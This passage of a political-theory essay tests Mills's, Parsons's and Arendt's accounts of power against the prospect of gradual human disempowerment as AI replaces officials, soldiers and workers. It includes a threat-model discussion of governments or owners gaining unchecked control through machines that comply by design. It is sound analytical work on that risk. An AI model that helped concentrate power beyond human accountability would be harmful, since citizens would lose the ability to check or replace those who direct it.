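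Domhoff describes something similar in American politics after Mills. Unions, civil rights groups, environmentalists and the women's movement all had organisations and members, but many white union members saw the other movements as threats to their jobs and status. In Domhoff's view, this lack of unity limited what the movements could achieve together. He also describes a deliberate corporate campaign against the unions from the 1960s onwards, so outsiders caused some of the weakness but not all of it.

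The two kinds of weakness can look the same to an outside observer. Read considers John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) the finest study in the tradition that Dahl's critics began. Gaventa asked why people in a poor Appalachian mining valley so rarely protested. A survey might have recorded them as apathetic, but he traced their silence to a long history of defeat by the company that owned most of the land. To tell this valley from the one without a flood wall, a researcher has to find out what happened to people who tried to act.

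### Looking for the gainer when AI takes over decisions

Someone who believed that the total amount of power is fixed would look for who gains the power that people lose as AI spreads. They would look first at the owners and officials at Mills's command posts, in this case the companies that own the AI systems, the government agencies that use them and the armed forces. They would count the AI systems themselves, or institutions that no person directs, among the gainers only if these owners and officials gained less than other people lost.

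Mills's definition can be used to test who holds power. Suppose a health ministry uses AI to divide money among hospitals, and the minister wants more of it to go to rural clinics. If the minister can make that happen over the objections of the staff, the software supplier and the city hospitals, then the minister holds power that administrators used to hold. A minister who tries and fails is not powerful in Mills's sense, despite signing the budget each year.

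Mills would not have accepted a plea of helplessness without testing it. In his reply to Tom Davidson, Jan Kulveit argues that officials may end up approving decisions they no longer shape. This resembles a view Mills encountered in the 1950s, that large institutions run themselves and their leaders merely play roles. Mills answered that leaders sometimes change their roles, as Napoleon did when he turned his consulate into an emperorship. But Mills also thought that the relation between elites and their roles differs from one period to another, so his examples do not settle whether officials who depend on AI could do the same.

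Mills's own evidence contradicts the claim that the total amount of power is always fixed, since he described both growing means of power and events that nobody steered. It is still a good rule to look for someone who gained, because gainers are often hard to see. They can keep an issue off the agenda or influence what people want, and they may prefer to be overlooked. Mills mockingly advised the leaders of his day to talk as though they had decided events that turned out well, and to say they had no choice when events turned out badly. A company that says competition forced it to replace its staff with AI may be telling the truth, but it would have reason to say so whether or not it was true.

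Similarly, an auditor who finds money missing from one account checks the others before accepting that it burned in a fire, because stopping too early could let a thief keep it. The missing money is not evidence against any particular cashier, so she needs a record of money arriving somewhere else, and she may find that only part of it did. For power, the equivalent evidence is somebody's new ability to settle matters that other people used to settle.

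Mills also thought that where people could have made a decision and did not, the investigator should ask who failed to make it. This question suits gradual disempowerment, which proceeds through many small choices. A single firm that replaces its workers may have been unable to stop the general trend, but a legislature that could have slowed the trend and chose not to had power over it, even if nobody there wanted the result. If the investigator finds no one who could have changed the course of events, even by acting with others, that is evidence that no one held the power to steer it.

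## Parsons and the comparison of power with money

Six years after his review of Mills, Parsons set out his own account of how societies produce power in *On the Concept of Political Power* (*Proceedings of the American Philosophical Society*, 1963). He compared power with money and elected leaders with bankers. Banks can increase the amount of money in an economy by lending out deposits, and Parsons thought leaders could increase the amount of power in a society in much the same way. Read considers this the most fully worked-out case for a variable total, despite its age and Parsons's sometimes unreadable prose.

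### Power as the ability to call on people's obligations

Parsons defined power as a generalized capacity to get members of an organised group to carry out binding obligations. The group must accept the obligations as legitimate because they serve its common goals, and members who refuse must expect a penalty.

Suppose a town council orders every household to send someone to dig drains for two days. The obligation is binding because even a household that opposed the drains has to send someone. It is legitimate if the residents accept that the council may give such orders for the town's benefit. A household that sends no one can expect a fine. The council's capacity is generalized because it can be used for other purposes, such as building a school the following year.

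A bandit who makes the same households dig at gunpoint gets the same drains, but Parsons would not call this an exercise of power, because the households give in to the bandit's wishes without thinking they owe him anything. Parsons compared such cases to using gold for barter. A seller who accepts a lump of gold because he wants the metal has swapped one good for another, and the gold has not served as money.

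Parsons treated power as one of four ways to get people to act. The others are paying them, persuading them, and appealing to commitments they already have. Dahl's definition of power covers all four, so Baldwin, in *Money and Power* (1971), found Parsons's labels needlessly confusing, but he thought the project behind them was sound. In Dahl's vocabulary, Parsons was comparing the power relations found in markets with those found in politics.

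The difference in vocabulary still affects the total. Suppose army officers overthrow an elected government and rule by terror. Mills would say that they had taken power from the ministers. On Parsons's definition, the ministers' power has mostly disappeared, because the officers can frighten people into complying but can't call on any obligation. The total has fallen and nobody has gained what was lost, although the officers clearly won. An AI system that people obeyed only out of fear would also hold no power in Parsons's sense, however completely it controlled them. These results follow from the definition alone, as the constant total did in the example of the two runners, so someone who thinks the officers are powerful has no reason to accept them. To persuade that person, Parsons needs a process that changes how much a society can do, and he intends his comparison with money to supply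 one.

### What money and power have in common

Without money, a baker who wants shoes has to find a shoemaker who wants bread. Money lets her sell to anyone and buy from anyone. Parsons stressed that the baker takes a risk, because she gives up bread for a banknote that is useless in itself. In return she can buy whatever is on sale, choose among sellers, wait for a better time and refuse bad terms. She accepts the note because she expects others to accept it from her. Parsons called money a generalized medium for this reason, and he thought power was another such medium.

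Citizens take a similar risk when they support a government in general instead of trading their support for a particular favour, because they have no guarantee of getting what they want. The government gains the freedom to choose which goals to pursue and when, and its orders then work much as banknotes do. A tax demand is only a piece of paper, but most people pay it without a visit from a bailiff.

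| | Money | Power |
|---|---|---|
| What its holder can do | Buy goods and services | Call on people to meet their obligations |
| Why people normally accept it | Confidence that others will accept it too | Belief that the orders are legitimate |
| What stands in reserve | Gold | Physical force |
| Which rules govern its use | Property | Authority |
| How the total can grow | Banks lend out deposits | Leaders use general support to make new commitments |

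The entry on reserves caused the most trouble. When Parsons wrote, foreign governments could exchange their dollars for American gold, but the United States had far too little to redeem every dollar. Likewise, a government has far too few police to arrest every taxpayer if all refuse to pay. Parsons and the political scientist Karl Deutsch, who worked on the analogy with him, thought that governments hold both gold and force in reserve for showdowns, when people doubt the ordinary symbols.

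Parsons traced the value of money both to gold and to confidence in the productivity of the whole economy. Baldwin objected that Parsons treated both explanations as respectable, when most economists consider the first simply wrong. Gold had not been legal tender in the United States since 1933, and people value it only because other people do. Baldwin feared that readers would conclude from the gold explanation that power ultimately comes from the barrel of a gun, as many people already believed.

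Events soon supported Baldwin about gold. In August 1971, the month his article appeared, President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, and dollars continued to circulate. Governments have not tried the equivalent experiment with power, which would be to give up their police. Force may matter more to power than gold does to money. If so, the analogy is weakest where Parsons's critics most wanted him to be precise.

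### How banks and leaders add to the total

Suppose a woman deposits 1,000 dollars in banknotes. Her bank's customers rarely all want their money on the same day, so the bank keeps 200 in reserve and lends 800 to a builder. She can still write cheques for 1,000 dollars, and the builder has 800 dollars in notes. Together they can spend 1,800 dollars, although only 1,000 existed before. The builder is no richer, since he owes the bank 800, but he can hire workers now instead of saving for years.

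Baldwin warned that people often get this process wrong. Deutsch and the sociologist James Coleman, for example, both assumed that a bank lends more than its customers deposit, which no bank could do. The bank in the example above lent only 800 of its 1,000 dollars. The amount of money grows further if the people the builder pays deposit the 800 dollars in a bank, which can then lend most of it again.

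| Step | New deposit | Kept in reserve | Lent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deposit | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Builder's money returns | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| Next borrower's money returns | 640 | 128 | 512 |
| All steps together | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Each deposit is four fifths of the one before, so the deposits add up to 1,000 ÷ 0.2 = 5,000. At the end, all the original notes are in reserve, and customers have 5,000 dollars in their accounts.

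In Parsons's comparison, voters are the depositors and elected leaders are the bankers. The deposit of 1,000 is the general support that voters give leaders without telling them exactly how to use it. The reserve of 200 is the support that leaders hold back to keep existing promises and survive some discontent. They use the remaining 800 to take on new commitments, which correspond to the bank's loans. Voters give up nothing permanently, because they can withdraw their support at the next election. Parsons compared the wait for an election with a bank's opening hours, since depositors can't withdraw their money at midnight either.

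Parsons thought that an election expanded power in this way only when there was a widespread feeling that "something ought to be done", members of the society were ready to take on new obligations, and leaders were willing to go beyond routine. His main example was the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s. The Social Security Act of 1935 shows what he had in mind. It obliged workers and employers to pay contributions and the government to pay pensions, so the government could provide for old age on a scale that had previously been impossible.

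Baldwin's correction applies to politics as well. Leaders can't lend support that they don't have, and the people who receive it must trust the system enough to put some of it back. If pensioners and contributors rely on the pension scheme and support the government that runs it, leaders can draw on that support for their next project. If everyone treats the pension as a one-off favour, the process stops after the first step. Baldwin, who was sceptical of most of the analogy, credited Parsons with showing how much politics depends on people's expectations of one another.

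The comparison also raises doubt about whether new commitments add power. When banks create money faster than the supply of goods grows, prices rise and each dollar buys less. Baldwin imagined a town where everyone wears a police uniform. People would be less likely to obey someone in uniform, and the real police officers would lose power. A government that doubles the number of its regulations but employs the same number of inspectors may find that people ignore half of them.

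A political loan, then, adds to total power-to only if it brings into use something that would otherwise have stood idle. The New Deal fits Parsons's account well here, because millions of Americans were out of work and the government could employ them on roads and dams without taking them away from other jobs. It is a harder case for power-over, because the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 obliged employers to bargain with their workers' unions, and employers lost the power to refuse. Mills, describing the same years, saw politicians balancing business against farmers and organised labour. Parsons and Mills can both be right, but Parsons's claim that the total grew depends on the gains outweighing what employers lost.

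### The fixed total as a special case

Parsons thought the total amount of power is fixed only when leaders add nothing to it. Suppose the bank's customers repay 100 dollars of their loans each month and the bank lends 100 dollars out again. The amount of money stays at 1,800, so if a baker gets this month's 100, a farmer who wanted it has to go without. Parsons called such a state a "circular flow", a term economists knew from Joseph Schumpeter's description of an economy that repeats itself from year to year.

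A government is in a circular flow if officials only carry out existing duties, with the same budget and the same laws. One ministry can then gain responsibilities only if another gives them up. Mills described Congress, the unions and the farm lobbies as bargaining mostly over shares of what already existed, which closely matches a circular flow. Parsons could accept this description as accurate for routine politics but deny that all politics works this way.

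People in a circular flow still benefit from power that earlier leaders created, as people in a stagnant economy still use its old railways. The total amount of power can therefore stay the same for decades even though it is not fixed. It can also fall if citizens withdraw the trust that supports it, which Parsons called power deflation. A researcher who studied only the decades when the total was steady would find that every gain in power came with a loss, and might wrongly conclude that this is always true.

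### Whether power circulates as money does

Baldwin's central objection is that politics has no common unit. In an economy with 500,000 goods and no money, each good would have 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good. People avoid this by agreeing to express all prices in one good, such as gold or rice, and only then can something serve as a medium of exchange. People have never agreed on such a unit for politics, so nobody can say how many votes a general is worth or how many tanks a judge's authority is worth.

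Parsons knew that power was harder to measure than money. He attributed this to the hierarchical character of power, since an order from a higher office overrides one from a lower office instead of adding to it. Baldwin thought this explanation was mistaken. He argued that soldiers and votes are as easy to count as pigs and gold, and that money differs because people have agreed to use it as a common measure. They could in principle have agreed on one for politics. He speculated that prehistoric people may have found political power easier to measure than purchasing power, if everyone accepted physical strength as the test.

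Baldwin also doubted that a political equivalent of money would be welcome. A police officer's badge works only on certain people and for certain purposes, and even a president's authority has fairly narrow limits in a Western democracy. In a totalitarian state, a ruling party membership card is much more like money than a badge is, because it may get its holder obeyed at home, in shops and on the street. Constitutions exist partly to prevent power from being used so widely.

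The lack of a common unit is less of a problem for Parsons's claim that total power can vary than for the rest of his analogy with money. If some people gain power and nobody loses any, the total has grown on any reasonable scale. Baldwin himself gives examples. Robinson Crusoe and Friday have no power over each other while they live on separate islands. When Friday arrives on Crusoe's island, one or both of them may gain some, and neither has any to lose. If Crusoe then handcuffs himself to Friday, each gains some control over where the other goes. But in the New Deal some people gained power and others lost it, so Parsons needs a common unit to show that the total changed, and he doesn't have one.

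Baldwin thought examples like Crusoe's showed that Parsons had solved "a problem that does not exist." Parsons had accused Dahl and others of assuming a fixed total, but nothing in their definitions requires one. Baldwin is right about the definitions, but the assumption entered through the research, when political scientists measured power by counting who won disputes. The definitions also don't count control over one's own behaviour as political power, a limitation Baldwin mentions only in passing. If Friday spends his days following Crusoe's orders, he has lost his independence but no power over anyone. Under a theory that counts only power over others, people could therefore lose all say in their own lives without losing any power.

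Baldwin also objected to how Parsons and Deutsch used the word "barter", which ordinarily means a direct exchange of things that both sides want to use. They called political exchange barter when its terms were specific, as when voters offer support in return for a new bridge. They thought it became like money when its terms were general, as when voters give broad support in return for broadly responsible government. He argued that swapping a truckload of assorted fruit for a boatload of miscellaneous goods is still barter, just in larger packages. Loyalty is itself the support that leaders want, and doesn't stand for anything else.

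On Baldwin's account, the closest thing to money in politics is a symbol of legitimate authority, such as a title, a uniform or a vote. When the townspeople in a western pin a sheriff's badge on John Wayne, he can give orders that he couldn't give before. These symbols are useful because they let drivers tell, for example, whether the man waving his arms at a crossroads is a policeman or a drunk.

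A defender of Parsons could point out that political support does pass from person to person, though mostly in one direction. Voters choose members of parliament, who support a prime minister, who appoints ministers, who authorise officials to spend money or inspect factories. Each of them values the authority partly because they can pass some of it on. But a shopkeeper can spend a customer's banknote anywhere, even with that customer, while the official can't use her authority to make the minister obey her. This difference weakens Parsons's comparison with ordinary shopping more than his comparison with banking, because banking depends mainly on trust and on how many people withdraw at once.

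### Whether force comes before legitimacy

The French sociologist François Chazel (1964) criticised the analogy on different grounds in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*. He argued that power is a concrete capacity based on the command of force, and that it exists before anyone recognises it as lawful. He also argued that power sets up its own relation, between a superior and a subordinate, rather than being, like money, an instrument that people use within relations.

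Parsons would have accepted part of this, since he described authority as a hierarchy of offices and treated the precedence of higher offices as a basic difference from money. But Chazel's point still matters for the banking comparison. A depositor is roughly the banker's equal and can switch banks or keep her money at home, whereas a citizen can rarely choose another state and can't opt out of the one she lives in. Parsons's account of voluntary deposits therefore fits the relation between voters and a party better than that between subjects and a state.

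Many states began in conquest, which gives some support to Chazel's view that power starts as force. But legitimacy can increase what a conqueror is able to do. Suppose a warlord has 100 soldiers and needs 10 to collect taxes from each village, so he can tax 10 villages at a time. If the villagers come to regard him as their rightful ruler, one clerk can collect from each village and the soldiers are free to do something else. The warlord now has more power in both Chazel's sense and Parsons's, and no rival lost any power to him. So even someone who thinks that power starts as force can agree with Parsons that acceptance increases it. They would still disagree about whether the warlord had power before the villagers accepted him, as Chazel would say and Parsons would deny.

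### How people come to agree, and what they get

Parsons's theory doesn't distinguish between villagers who accept the warlord because he protects them and villagers who accept him because their grandparents learned never to complain. Anthony Giddens made this the main point of *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons*. He argued that Parsons mostly either dismissed the questions raised by theorists of coercion as unimportant or ignored them. Giddens thought the real dispute was about how people come to share values and how the agreement lasts, rather than whether shared values hold societies together, as Parsons and his opponent Ralf Dahrendorf had framed it.

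Since about 1960, critics have accused Parsons of placing consensus above conflict, and they have often added that he was a conservative with little regard for democracy or individual freedom. Gerhardt (2017), in *Confrontations and Controversies in the Theory of Talcott Parsons*, argues that these accusations are wrong. Even if Parsons was a convinced democrat, that does not answer Giddens's objection, which is about what the theory leaves out.

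Parsons's best answer is that his theory does include coercion, since his definition of power mentions penalties and a bank must be able to make borrowers repay. He could also say that a bank works the same way whatever made its customers trust it. A fraudulent bank with a reassuring name can attract deposits and make loans until people find out. On this reading, propaganda and habit can create power too, and Giddens's question becomes a separate one about where trust comes from. But if Parsons gives this answer, he can no longer take the growth of power as a sign that a society is pursuing goals its members share, which is how he usually described it.

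Read makes the related complaint that Parsons assumed a society uses its collective power for collective goals, but gave no way to distinguish a shared goal from a privileged group's interest presented as everyone's. Parsons's theory fits the growth of an oligarchy's power as well as a democracy's. Michael Mann later applied it to the first states, where by his account most people lost out.

Read's most important objection is that Parsons explained how the power of a whole society grows but never said how much of it individuals receive. Read compares him to an economist who can track a country's total output but has nothing to say about an ordinary household's income. Suppose five households earn 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60, for a total of 100. If they later earn 9, 9, 9, 9 and 84, the total rises to 120 but the median household's income falls from 10 to 9, which the total doesn't show.

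Parsons could have avoided this problem. In his review of Mills he described wealth as something that individuals and groups of every size can use, but when he discussed power he wrote almost entirely about the government's. In his account, citizens entrust power to their leaders and then obey them. Read finds this closer to Hobbes than to democracy, and thinks it is unclear whether Parsons's citizens bind themselves to become more powerful or to make someone else powerful.

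In Parsons's defence, he did count a vote as a small amount of power, because votes together decide who takes office. He could also answer whether the total is fixed without saying how it is divided. His comparison with money supports him too, since the woman in the banking example keeps her 1,000 dollars while the builder spends 800. Similarly, voters keep their own power after lending it to leaders if they can still remove those leaders.

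Mark Haugaard, a political theorist whose 2010 article Read discusses, shows how this might work between rivals. The loser of a contest without rules may stay beneath the winner for good, whereas the loser in a democracy keeps the ability to compete. Haugaard concludes that democratic rules increase the power of the system as a whole, and unlike Parsons, he also explains what each party gets. Read adds that Haugaard's argument holds only if the losers have a real chance of winning later. A minority that loses every election may appear to keep its power but can't use it, like a depositor whose bank never opens.

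## Power deflation and how everyone can lose power together

Parsons thought that leaders' efforts to add to a society's power could go wrong in two opposite ways, which he named by analogy with money. In power inflation, leaders make more commitments than they can honour. In power deflation, supporters stop giving leaders general support and demand that they honour every existing commitment at once. In his theory, a whole society can lose power through deflation without anyone gaining what it lost.

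Suppose a town council can call on 100 households for two days' work each a year, or 200 days in all. It promises drains to one neighbourhood, a school to another and a bridge to a third, and each project needs 150 days. Households see projects stall, and some stop turning up. The head of public works has the same title and legal authority as before, but her orders achieve less, just as a banknote buys less after prices rise.

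Inflation of this kind can turn into deflation. Each neighbourhood may now refuse to work on any project but its own. Each of the three projects then gets about 67 of the 200 days, and the town finishes none of them. Yet each neighbourhood is behaving sensibly, because it would get nothing back for helping neighbourhoods that keep their labour for themselves.

Parsons compared this to a run on a bank. In the earlier example, customers had 5,000 dollars in accounts backed by 1,000 dollars in notes. If they withdraw 200 dollars in notes and keep them at home, the banks have 800 left. With a reserve of one fifth, that supports only 4,000 dollars in accounts, so the banks must call in loans. Customers then have 4,200 dollars in notes and accounts together, 800 less than before, and no one has gained the 800 they lost.

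The customers do come away from the run with 200 dollars in their hands, and people who withdraw political support likewise get some freedom back. When the United States ended conscription in 1973, after years of protest against the Vietnam War, presidents lost the power to draft young men, who could now decide for themselves whether to serve. That was at least partly a transfer of power. Power shrinks overall only if what people can do together falls by more than what they can do separately rises. It probably does shrink in the town, because a household can't use its two free days to build a school on its own.

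### McCarthy and the demand for proof of loyalty

Parsons's example of a deflationary spiral was McCarthyism, the search for Communists in American public life. Read explains that Parsons thought it undermined the trust that legitimate power needs. The history fits the comparison with a bank run fairly well.

President Truman began checking the loyalty of federal employees in 1947, and in February 1950 Senator McCarthy said he had a list of Communists in the State Department. He never proved it, but suspicion spread, partly because a real spy would also have denied the charge. People had normally trusted officials after years of good service, but now they demanded proof of loyalty again and again, much as nervous customers demand gold for their banknotes.

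People in responsible positions then stopped taking risks. In 1951 the State Department dismissed John Service, a diplomat who had reported from wartime China on the Communists' strength, and his colleagues could see that sending home unwelcome news was dangerous. Senators were careful too. Millard Tydings, who had led an inquiry that rejected McCarthy's charges, lost his seat in 1950. In February 1954, only one senator voted against funding McCarthy's investigations.

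By then McCarthy was accusing the Army, which answered to a president of his own party, and cooperation between parts of the government was breaking down. In May 1954 Eisenhower forbade officials to testify about their internal discussions. Millions of people watched McCarthy's behaviour at televised hearings that spring, and in December the Senate condemned him by 67 votes to 22. A panic can end this suddenly because it depends on what people expect of one another. Once a few senators had opposed McCarthy without being ruined, the others had less reason to be afraid.

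McCarthy clearly gained for a time, since he got his way against the resistance of whole departments, which is what Mills meant by power. Parsons could answer that people gave in to McCarthy out of fear, which doesn't count as power in his sense. This answer is only partial, because from 1953 McCarthy chaired a Senate subcommittee and could summon witnesses who had a legal duty to appear. At its height, then, McCarthyism had a winner, and it looks like the case in which one party gains part of what the others lose. By 1955 McCarthy had lost his gains as well, while the State Department still lacked some of its best experts on China, so whether there was a winner depends on the date at which gains and losses are counted.

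How far the total fell is also uncertain. Parsons did not measure it, and the government fought a war in Korea and more than tripled its military spending during the same years. The long survey series in Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government* (2024) begins only in 1958, when 73% of Americans said they could usually or nearly always rely on Washington to do what was right. Either public trust recovered within four years of McCarthy's fall, or it had never dropped much and the spiral mainly affected officials and politicians.

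### Deflation before revolutions

The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson took up Parsons's term "power deflation" in *Revolutionary Change* (1966). According to the sociologist Charles Tilly's *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978), Johnson used it for periods of change in which a society depends increasingly on the authorities' use of force to hold it together. In Parsons's comparison of power to money, this is like a government having to pay in gold because people no longer accept its notes.

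Johnson did not think deflation was enough to cause a revolution. The authorities must also fail to find policies that keep ordinary people's confidence. Then some event, often an accident, must deprive the authorities of the means to enforce obedience, or lead revolutionaries to believe they can take those means away. *Chalmers Johnson On Revolution*, a reader's notes on the book, ranks defeat in war as the most important such event. According to the same notes, Johnson held that elites with full control of their armed forces are "impregnable".

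Russia in 1917 shows how power can disappear before anyone else acquires it. After three years of war, soldiers in Petrograd refused to fire on crowds and joined them, and the tsar abdicated. The new Provisional Government held the ministries, but the city's soviet, a council of workers and soldiers, told troops to obey the government only when its orders did not conflict with the soviet's own. For several months, neither body could count on people to fulfill their obligations as the tsar's officials once had. The Bolsheviks later built a powerful state, but much of its power was new, and they had to fight a civil war to create it.

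Tilly reports that Johnson proposed the suicide rate as the main index of disequilibrium, the wider social strain that in Johnson's theory can include power deflation. This is a weak measure, because suicide rates change for many reasons unrelated to government. Without a good independent measure, a researcher who finds power deflation before every revolution may only be inferring it from the revolution itself.

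Johnson's definition suggests that a better measure is how much force a government needs to get a given amount of compliance. If a government once needed one clerk to collect a village's taxes and now needs ten soldiers, its power has deflated. This measure would still miss compliance that comes from fear of past force, as when villagers pay the clerk because they remember the soldiers.

More broadly, Tilly criticises theories of this type for concentrating on people's discontent and neglecting how they organise. People who distrust their government but can't act together may keep paying taxes and obeying, so trust can fall without power falling.

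### What surveys of trust can show

Surveys are the closest we have to a long record of political trust. In a series that began in 1958, American trust in government rose from 73% that year to 77% in 1964, then fell to 36% by 1974. Bell (2025) reports in *Public Trust in Government* that it was 17% in September 2025, down from 22% a year earlier. In October 2026, Jones (2026) reported in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* that the polling company Gallup had found record lows in trust in each of the three branches of government, and in the government's handling of both domestic and international problems. Saad (2026) reports in *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* that Gallup's average for confidence in national institutions has been below 30% for five years in a row.

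Americans also have less confidence in one another. In *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters*, Scribner (2026) reports that, according to Gallup, 51% trust the American people's democratic judgment, down from 54% in 2024. Trust in people who hold or seek office fell from 46% to 42% over the same two years. Distrust of other voters matters for Parsons's theory because a bank run starts when customers doubt one another as well as the bank.

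Much of the movement in these surveys, however, depends on who is president. Pew Research Center's *Trust in government by party and ideology* shows that the share of liberal Democrats who trust the federal government fell from 33% in May 2024, under President Biden, to 5% in September 2025, under President Trump. Among conservative Republicans it rose from 7% to 26%. AP-NORC (2026) found the same pattern in trust in information from federal agencies. The share of Democrats with at least a moderate amount of trust dropped from 72% to 41% in two years, while the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%. Someone who trusts the government only when her own party runs it seems to have lost trust in the other party rather than in government itself.

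AP-NORC also asked a question closer to what Parsons meant. Two months before the November 2026 midterms, 34% of adults had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in government certifications of the results, and 32% had little or none. If losing parties stop believing the count, they have less reason to accept defeat and wait for the next election, and the government loses a kind of support that should not depend on who is in office.

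People may also tell pollsters one thing and do another. The Internal Revenue Service estimated that Americans paid about 85% of the federal tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time, slightly more than its estimate for 2001. Employers deduct much of this tax before workers see it, so the figure partly reflects good administration. The government also took on large new commitments while trust collapsed between 1964 and 1974, including public health insurance for the elderly in 1965 and the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. Low trust may make such commitments harder to keep, but the survey figures alone don't establish that American power has deflated.

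### When a state no longer needs its citizens' commitments

Neither Parsons nor Johnson wrote about AI replacing officials, soldiers and workers, so applying their ideas to it is an inference. AI could cause power deflation in the ordinary way if people lose trust in a government because of how it uses the technology. For example, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using an algorithm that scored families for risk, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Such a scandal gives citizens a reason to withdraw their support.

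Kulveit and colleagues describe a different process, in which rulers stop needing people's commitments, whether or not people still trust those rulers. Power in Parsons's sense works only through obligations, such as an official's obligation to carry out an order. A machine that complies by design has accepted no obligation, so whoever uses it is not exercising power over it in this sense. The invented figures below show how many tasks a government can carry out in a day.

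| Situation | Tasks done by people under obligation | Tasks done by machines | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| People withdraw their trust | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Machines replace people | 50 | 2,950 | 3,000 |

In this simplified example, the number of tasks done by people under obligation stands for power in Parsons's sense. It falls by 60% when people withdraw their trust and by 95% when machines replace them, although in the second case the government can do three times as much as before. A real government would keep some power that the table leaves out, since it would still expect citizens to obey its laws and companies to pay tax on their profits. The result also depends on the machines complying by design, because an AI system that could refuse orders it judged illegitimate would be more like an official.

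A critic can fairly object that power falls in the last row only because Parsons's definition ignores machines. Anyone who defines power as the capacity to bring about outcomes will say that the government has become more powerful, and the example doesn't show that they are wrong. Parsons's treatment of officers who rule by terror has the same weakness.

The definition does point to a real change, whatever we call it. Before the machines arrived, a policy needed the cooperation of 1,000 people, and if half of them had thought it illegitimate and refused, half the work would have stopped. Afterwards only 50 people can refuse, and they can hold up less than 2% of the work. But described this way, the change also looks more like a transfer. If a president or a company's owners direct the machines, they can now do things that officials could once have blocked, and Mills would say that they had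 gained power at the officials' expense. So replacement by AI is weaker evidence than a bank run that power can vanish without anyone gaining it. It supports that claim only if nobody, human or otherwise, gains control of what the machines do.

A society also recovers more easily when people withdraw their trust than when their commitments are no longer needed. When people withdraw their trust, taxes go unpaid and projects stop, so leaders soon notice and have a reason to win it back. McCarthyism was short-lived partly because senators, generals and the president still needed one another. A government that runs on machines may lose its citizens' trust without any of its services failing, and would then have little reason to regain it.

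The two processes could be worse in combination. In Johnson's account, a government that has come to depend on force usually falls when its army weakens or changes sides, as in Petrograd. Machines designed to comply would not change sides. A government with enough of them could survive for a long time with almost no power in Parsons's sense, and its citizens might neither trust it nor have a realistic way to replace it.

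## Arendt and Mann on power that comes from acting together

In *On Violence*, Hannah Arendt (1969) wrote that no government has ever relied on violence alone, because even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers willing to work for him. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they could not switch sides and would let one man destroy whomever he pleased by pushing a button. Arendt defined power as belonging only to people who act together, so by her definition this man would have none, even though most people would call him the most powerful man in history.

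### Power, strength and violence

Arendt complained that political scientists used "power", "strength" and "violence" almost interchangeably. For her, strength belongs to an individual, and violence relies on tools that multiply strength. Power is the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert", and a group has it only while it stays together. A president is "in power" because a number of people have authorised him to act in their name. If they desert him, he has only his own strength and whatever weapons he can operate himself.

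Arendt found in Mills and many others the idea that violence is the ultimate kind of power, and she argued against it. If power were simply the ability to make people obey, she reasoned, the greatest power would come from the barrel of a gun, and a policeman's order would hardly differ from a robber's. She thought laws work because citizens support them. Parsons similarly saw power as a collective resource that depends on legitimacy. But he thought leaders could hold power and decide later how to use it, whereas Arendt, in *The Human Condition* (1958), denied that anyone can store power as they store weapons. She wrote that it appears when people act together and "vanishes the moment they disperse".

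Twenty singers in a choir can perform a piece in four parts, which none of them can do alone. If they stop meeting, each still has her voice, but they can no longer perform the piece. A rival choir may sell more tickets, but it sings no better than before. In the same way, a people can lose its power without anyone else gaining it, though someone may still take over the buildings, weapons and titles.

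Arendt's main example was the French student revolt of May 1968. The students set out to challenge the universities and, to their own astonishment, the whole political system began to fall apart. Arendt wrote that power was "in the street", but the students were not prepared to seize it and President de Gaulle was. He travelled to Germany to see the generals commanding French troops there, and Arendt thought it significant that he had to win their support with concessions instead of giving them orders. The period when nobody held power was short, and de Gaulle's party won the June elections easily. But Arendt believed that other governments had lasted for long periods after losing all their power, because nobody tested them. If so, people may not notice a loss of power until long after it happens.

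In one of Arendt's smaller examples, nobody gains. Around New Year 1969, the doors of a New York subway train failed and the staff asked the passengers to get off. The passengers refused, and the line shut down for four hours, delaying more than 50,000 people. She cited this as a failure of authority, which she distinguished from power. The staff had lost the ability to clear a train, and the passengers had a long wait and gained nothing by refusing.

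Violence can also reduce the total amount of power. Arendt saw the 1968 confrontation between Soviet tanks and unarmed Czechoslovaks as a nearly pure case of violence against power. She argued that violence can destroy a people's power but can't create any, and that a government that substitutes violence for power loses some of its own even when it wins. She thought a tyrant ends up impotent for a related reason. He keeps his subjects isolated and afraid of one another, so they can't act together and he can achieve very little with them.

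Arendt also wrote that power can grow. Dividing it need not reduce it, and branches of government that check one another can generate more power between them, as long as they don't reach a stalemate. This makes her view variable-sum, though she never used the term.

Some of these results follow from the definition alone, as with Parsons's officers who rule by terror. But groups have abilities that disappear when the group does, whether or not we call those abilities power.

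### Rule by Nobody

Arendt thought people could also stop acting together even when no tyrant isolates them. In *The Human Condition* she compared modern society to an enormous household. The ancient household had a master who decided what was good for everyone in it. Modern societies assume that they have a single interest, which economists claim to identify, and expect people to behave predictably in line with it. Once people do, no master is needed. Yet "the rule by nobody is not necessarily no-rule", she wrote, and it can be among the most tyrannical kinds of rule.

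Arendt's main example was bureaucracy. Suppose an office rejects a woman's claim for a disability pension. The clerk applied a scoring table, his manager has to keep to a budget, the ministry is following a statute, and the committee that drafted the statute disbanded years ago. Each of them can honestly say that the decision wasn't theirs. Arendt argued that if tyranny is government that doesn't have to answer for what it does, bureaucracy is the most tyrannical government of all, because there is nobody the woman could ask for an answer. She called it "a tyranny without a tyrant", in which everyone is equally powerless. Unless a system without a ruler can hold power, nobody has gained the power that the citizens lost.

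Arendt believed this explained why students were rebelling against bureaucracies in both East and West. She thought people find violence more attractive when they have nobody to argue with.

The woman probably can't find out who is responsible for the decision, but it is harder to believe that nobody is. Mills would have looked for a minister who could change the scoring table, and Arendt's own account leaves room for one. She wrote that huge party machines had overruled the voice of citizens everywhere, and that these machines represented their functionaries rather than their members. Those functionaries seem to be a human group that gained power. Her phrase fits best where even the people at the top cannot change what the system does.

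### Read's objections

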